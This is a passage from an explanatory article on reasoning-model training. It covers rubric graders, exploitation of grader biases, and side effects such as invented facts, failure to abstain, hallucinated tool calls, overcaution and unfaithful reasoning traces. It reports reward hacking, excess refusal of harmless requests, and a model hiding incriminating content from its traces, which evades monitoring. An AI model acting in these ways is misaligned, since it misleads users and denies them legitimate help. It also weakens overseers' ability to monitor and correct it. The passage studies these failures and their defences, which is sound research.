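| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 | 1.0/5.3 = 0.19 |

The dangerous answer scores higher than the safe one, so GRPO would favour it if the group contained no better response. A complete answer would score 1, but the example shows why a weighted sum can be unreliable. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by instead giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating.

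They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The table gives scores on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench.

| Reward in training | HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
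| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

The paper's headline relative gain of up to 31% is over ratings that use neither a rubric nor a reference. The best rubric adds about 4 points over ratings with a reference in this table. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, so a model that had learned its grading biases would score well. Those biases are less likely to explain the relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key.

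*R2-Write* extends this kind of training to writing. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on traces in which a model drafts a text, finds faults in it and revises it. They then trained it with PPO, using a grader that compared each response with a good reference text under a rubric. The WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8, close to GPT-5's 85.9. Fine-tuning alone reached 80.7, about three-quarters of the gain, but reinforcement learning without that fine-tuning reached 78.4. Turning on the thinking that Qwen3-8B had already learned added 0.6 points.

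### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the reward, including features that the grader scores higher for no good reason. GRPO can magnify a slight bias in the grader, just as it magnified the small bonus for running code early. Suppose eight responses are equally good, but the grader gives four of them an extra 0.02 because they end with a confident summary. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if four responses had been right and four wrong. After many such updates, nearly every response will end with a confident summary. DeepSeek kept R1's training on preference rewards short for a similar reason.

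Models that grade creative work make many errors that a model trained on their scores could exploit. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports accuracies between 52% and 57% for four models that judged 60 pieces of creative writing, where guessing would give about 50%. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a small preference-trained model asked to pick the more creative of two stories chose a scrambled copy over the intact story 60% of the time. Both results come from tests of graders, not of models trained on their scores, so they don't show how often exploitation happens.

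Developers have several partial defences:

- **More specific grading.** Rubrics made graders of every size agree more often with human preferences in tests by Gunjal and colleagues, and helped small graders most.
- **Comparison instead of scoring.** *UniCreative* (2026) has its grader write criteria for each request and then choose between two texts. This grader agreed with a benchmark's preferences 80.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
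- **Conditions on the reward.** Liu and colleagues reward useful self-criticism in the trace only if the final text at least ties with the reference, so a model can't earn credit by criticising a bad draft elegantly.
- **Mixed rewards.** *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which rubrics for open questions and answer keys for closed ones did better together than either did alone.

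None of these removes the need to test the finished model with people, or at least with a grader that was not used in training.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Optimists expect these methods to spread because judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it. A reader can notice that a legal brief is missing an argument even if they couldn't have written the brief. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tries to exploit this gap between generation and verification. If the gap is wide enough, a mediocre grader can train a better writer, and progress in reasoning should widen the gap further by improving the graders.

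Some evidence supports this. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that on difficult chat comparisons, thinking let a judge get 22.5% of cases right that it got wrong without thinking. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports that thinking usually helps models judge legal answers too. The medical results and a trained verifier's success on mathematical proofs are further evidence.

Sceptics reply that a model can't learn distinctions its grader doesn't make. Three findings support them. The judges of creativity performed near chance, and another judge preferred reasoning models in 59 of 60 story pairs. Scores also fell from 35.9% to 32.0% when Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics were written without a reference answer, so some of the expertise evidently came from that answer and not from the grader.

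Each view fits the evidence for some tasks. In medicine, law and factual reports, experts can name most of what makes an answer bad, and a grader can check for those faults. Fiction is harder because the seven students who compared stories agreed barely more often than chance, so there is no single target to train towards.

Taste also varies with expertise. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared human writing with text from models given only a prompt. Experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time, and lay readers 44.0%. After the models were fine-tuned on high-quality books, without reasoning training, the experts preferred the models' text 62.2% of the time. A grader with the lay readers' taste would have had little reason to change the text the models produced before fine-tuning.

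## What got worse or failed to improve?

RLVR rewards a model for reaching the right answer but not for admitting ignorance or keeping to a word limit, so such skills can decline while test scores rise. Overthinking, language mixing and cheating by agents are side effects of this kind. Researchers have found others by giving models unanswerable questions, tasks without the right tool, and instructions unrelated to the solution.

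### Invented facts

In OpenAI's own tests, o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, invented facts about people more often than o1 did. The first two columns of the table give the scores that OpenAI (2025) published for PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts. These scores don't add up to 100%, presumably because the models declined to answer the remaining questions. The last two columns depend on that assumption.

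| Model | Right (%) | Invented (%) | Declined (%) | Invented, as a share of all questions not answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 30 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 80 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 75 |

o3 answered 29 points more of the questions than o1, which brought 12 points of extra right answers and 17 of extra wrong ones. This fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. OpenAI attributes o4-mini's result partly to its size, since smaller models know fewer facts, and says that the difference between o1 and o3 needs more research. All three are reasoning models, so the comparison can't show what reasoning training did to a chat model.

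This fault can be reduced. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported hallucination rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on its AA-Omniscience test. The test defines the rate the same way as the last column of the table but uses different questions, so the 51% doesn't show that Astra is better than o3 or worse than o1. Astra's accuracy was also 4 percentage points higher than Sol's, so its lower hallucination rate didn't come from declining questions it could have answered correctly. Astra still gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, to about half the questions it didn't answer correctly.

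### Questions that have no answer

If a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight, a model should ask for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer definitively, including questions with false premises, questions with missing details and questions that nobody can answer yet. It measures recall, the share of these questions to which a model did not give a definite answer. Llama 3.1 8B judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

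AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with chat models of the same size and family: DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B. Recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined to answer, was 24% lower on average after reasoning training, and it fell on mathematics and science too. When a question left out a necessary detail, the reasoning models often made one up and solved the completed problem.

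Both of these reasoning models learned by imitating traces, so the 24% doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 provides better evidence because its developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training raised recall in most categories, but the RLVR stage that followed lowered it.

When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another. Raising o1's effort setting gave mixed results. The reasoning traces expressed doubt more often than the final answers did, so the models seem to detect a problem and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without adding many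 needless abstentions, which suggests that part of the loss comes from the models' default behavior.

The results on calibration are more favourable. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. Yoon and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) that reasoning models were better calibrated than their chat counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. This is compatible with the previous result, because a model can give a sensible confidence estimate when asked for one and still answer a flawed question without being asked how confident it is.

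### Instructions

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 mathematics problems with added instructions such as "use no commas" or "answer in Chinese". A program checked whether each response followed them. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on only 50.7% of the problems.

Several pretrained Qwen2.5 models were trained on mathematics in different ways to measure the effect. These results are for the 7-billion-parameter general model.

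| Training | All instructions followed (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Fine-tuning on traces | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLVR | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| RLVR alone | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| RLVR alone, with a small format reward | 14.5 | 24.8 |

Fine-tuning reduced instruction following more than reinforcement learning did, and adding a format reward of 0.1 for using the reasoning tags recovered most of the loss from RLVR alone. In the other three models, the decline never exceeded about 2 points, or nine problems, and one version trained with the format reward improved slightly, although Fu and colleagues describe the decline as consistent across models. Those three pretrained models followed few instructions to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall.

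Models followed fewer instructions when their reasoning traces were longer. Harder problems also produce longer traces, so one experiment varied length directly by continuing to train DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with RLVR under different length limits. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model followed all instructions on 19.0% of problems and averaged 28.7% in mathematics. With a limit of about 8,000, it followed all instructions on 14.3% of problems and averaged 39.8% in mathematics.

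The proposed explanation is that a long reasoning trace puts the instruction far from the answer. Repeating the instruction at the end of the trace supports this, since it raised Qwen3-32B's instruction-following score from 43.8% to 59.3%. But it also lowered the share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 63.8%.

Models are worse at following instructions about the reasoning itself. In tests of open models including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, *ReasonIF* (2025) found that the models followed instructions about the language, format or length of their reasoning in fewer than 25% of traces.

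### Calls to tools that do not exist

An agent without a clock should say that it can't check when asked for the current time. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. In one condition the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

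One study used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, to use tools. One version had to reason before each tool call, and the other called tools directly.

| Version | Hallucination, no tools (%) | Hallucination, irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| RL without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
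| RL with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated with the reasoning step more than with reinforcement learning in general. Their comparison is a good one because both versions had the same data and reward function, but the version with reasoning also learned far more from the training. Comparing the versions at equal reward would show whether reasoning or more successful training in calling tools was responsible. Overfitting to tool tasks can't be the whole cause, because GRPO on school mathematics, without tools, also raised the rates.

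The paper's other comparisons are less controlled. One sets DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which hallucinated tools in 74.3% of cases when none were available, against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But DeepSeek built its model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the two differ in more than reasoning. Comparing Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off avoids that problem. Turning thinking on raised the hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4% when no tools were available, an increase of about four requests, and from 36.2% to 56.8% when an irrelevant tool was available.

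Qwen3 rarely invented tools when it had none, so a reasoning model needn't do this often. Fixing a model that does was harder, since prompting helped only marginally, and training on pairs of good and bad responses reduced hallucination but made the model substantially less useful. The tests of abstention, instruction following and tool calls all used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have improved.

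### Refusals and safety rules

A model fine-tuned to reason can also become more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found that further safety training restored the refusals but lowered reasoning accuracy. They trained for reasoning first and safety second, so the result may not apply to other ways of combining the two.

OpenAI instead teaches its models to reason about the safety rules themselves, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Its o1 announcement reported that o1-preview scored 0.84 on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o. A long trace lets the model recognise a disguised request and recall the rule that covers it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models' safety training may have differed in other ways.

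Models can also become too cautious. In OpenAI's tests of image requests, o3 complied with 55% of the harmless ones, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, while its share of safe outcomes was only slightly higher, at 98% compared with 96%. More recent models seem to have improved on both measures. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

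### Do right answers come from sound reasoning?

A model may settle on a correct answer before it writes the long trace that appears to produce it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) asks whether the trace changes the answer. The researchers cut the trace after each token $k$, and calculate the probability $p_k$ that the model would give its eventual answer at that point. With $p_T$ for the probability after the full trace of $T$ tokens,

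$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. CIR is zero if the model assigns its answer a 90% probability from the first token to the last, and about 0.27 bits if the probability jumps from 10% to 90% halfway through.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the trace with the answer deleted and works out the answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if both results agree and 0 otherwise.

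Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. Training generally raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In an extreme case, a Llama model's entire trace on a number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its prompt.

CIR can understate how much a trace contributes, because it depends on when the answer becomes clear. If the jump from 10% to 90% comes after the first tenth of the trace and the model uses the rest for checking, CIR is only 0.05, even though the answer depended on that first tenth. The researchers therefore also trained models to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, these models did about 5 points better than the ones that reasoned, so the traces were contributing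 little there. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned did 18 points better.

Answer-only rewards permit this because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. When the model can solve a puzzle without its trace, attempts with empty traces succeed as often as attempts with careful ones, so the reward doesn't favour careful traces. Training does strengthen the steps when the model needs them, because attempts that include them succeed more often. On the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

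On eight tasks where CIR and SR had been near zero, it helped to fine-tune the model before RLVR on o3-mini traces with the final answers removed. With 64 traces, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 without traces. Accuracy was also clearly higher than the roughly 30% reached without them. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures, without expert traces or a loss of accuracy.

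These models had at most 7 billion parameters and 1,024 tokens for thinking, so the proportions may not hold for frontier models, which work on problems they can't solve without reasoning first. Even when a model needs its trace to solve a problem, the trace can leave things out. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls the content of its traces better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in them, which makes it harder to monitor.

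### Costs of the reward and costs of the training data

Some of these losses follow from the reward itself. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of success is worth making. More training problems of the same kind won't change that, but a penalty can. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ and declining costs nothing, a model that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering only when

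$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) took a related approach. It had the model state its confidence and subtracted the squared error of that estimate from the reward. This improved calibration in the paper's experiments, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse.

Other losses probably come from a narrow selection of training problems. If every training problem has a solution, the model gets no practice at recognising problems that have none. A developer could add flawed problems whose correct answer is that no answer exists, and the usual reward for matching the correct answer would then teach the model to recognise them. The loss in instruction following seems to have the same cause, since R1 got better at it once DeepSeek added general tasks and preference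 rewards.

Invented tool calls may have both causes. Training on tasks where a suitable tool is always available would teach a model to call one every time, but that can't explain why training on mathematics had a similar effect. Unhelpful traces are more clearly the result of a faulty reward. Fine-tuning on good traces gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, but an answer-only reward gives useful and unhelpful traces the same score when both lead to the right answer. The benefit of fine-tuning might therefore fade in a training run as long as R1-Zero's.
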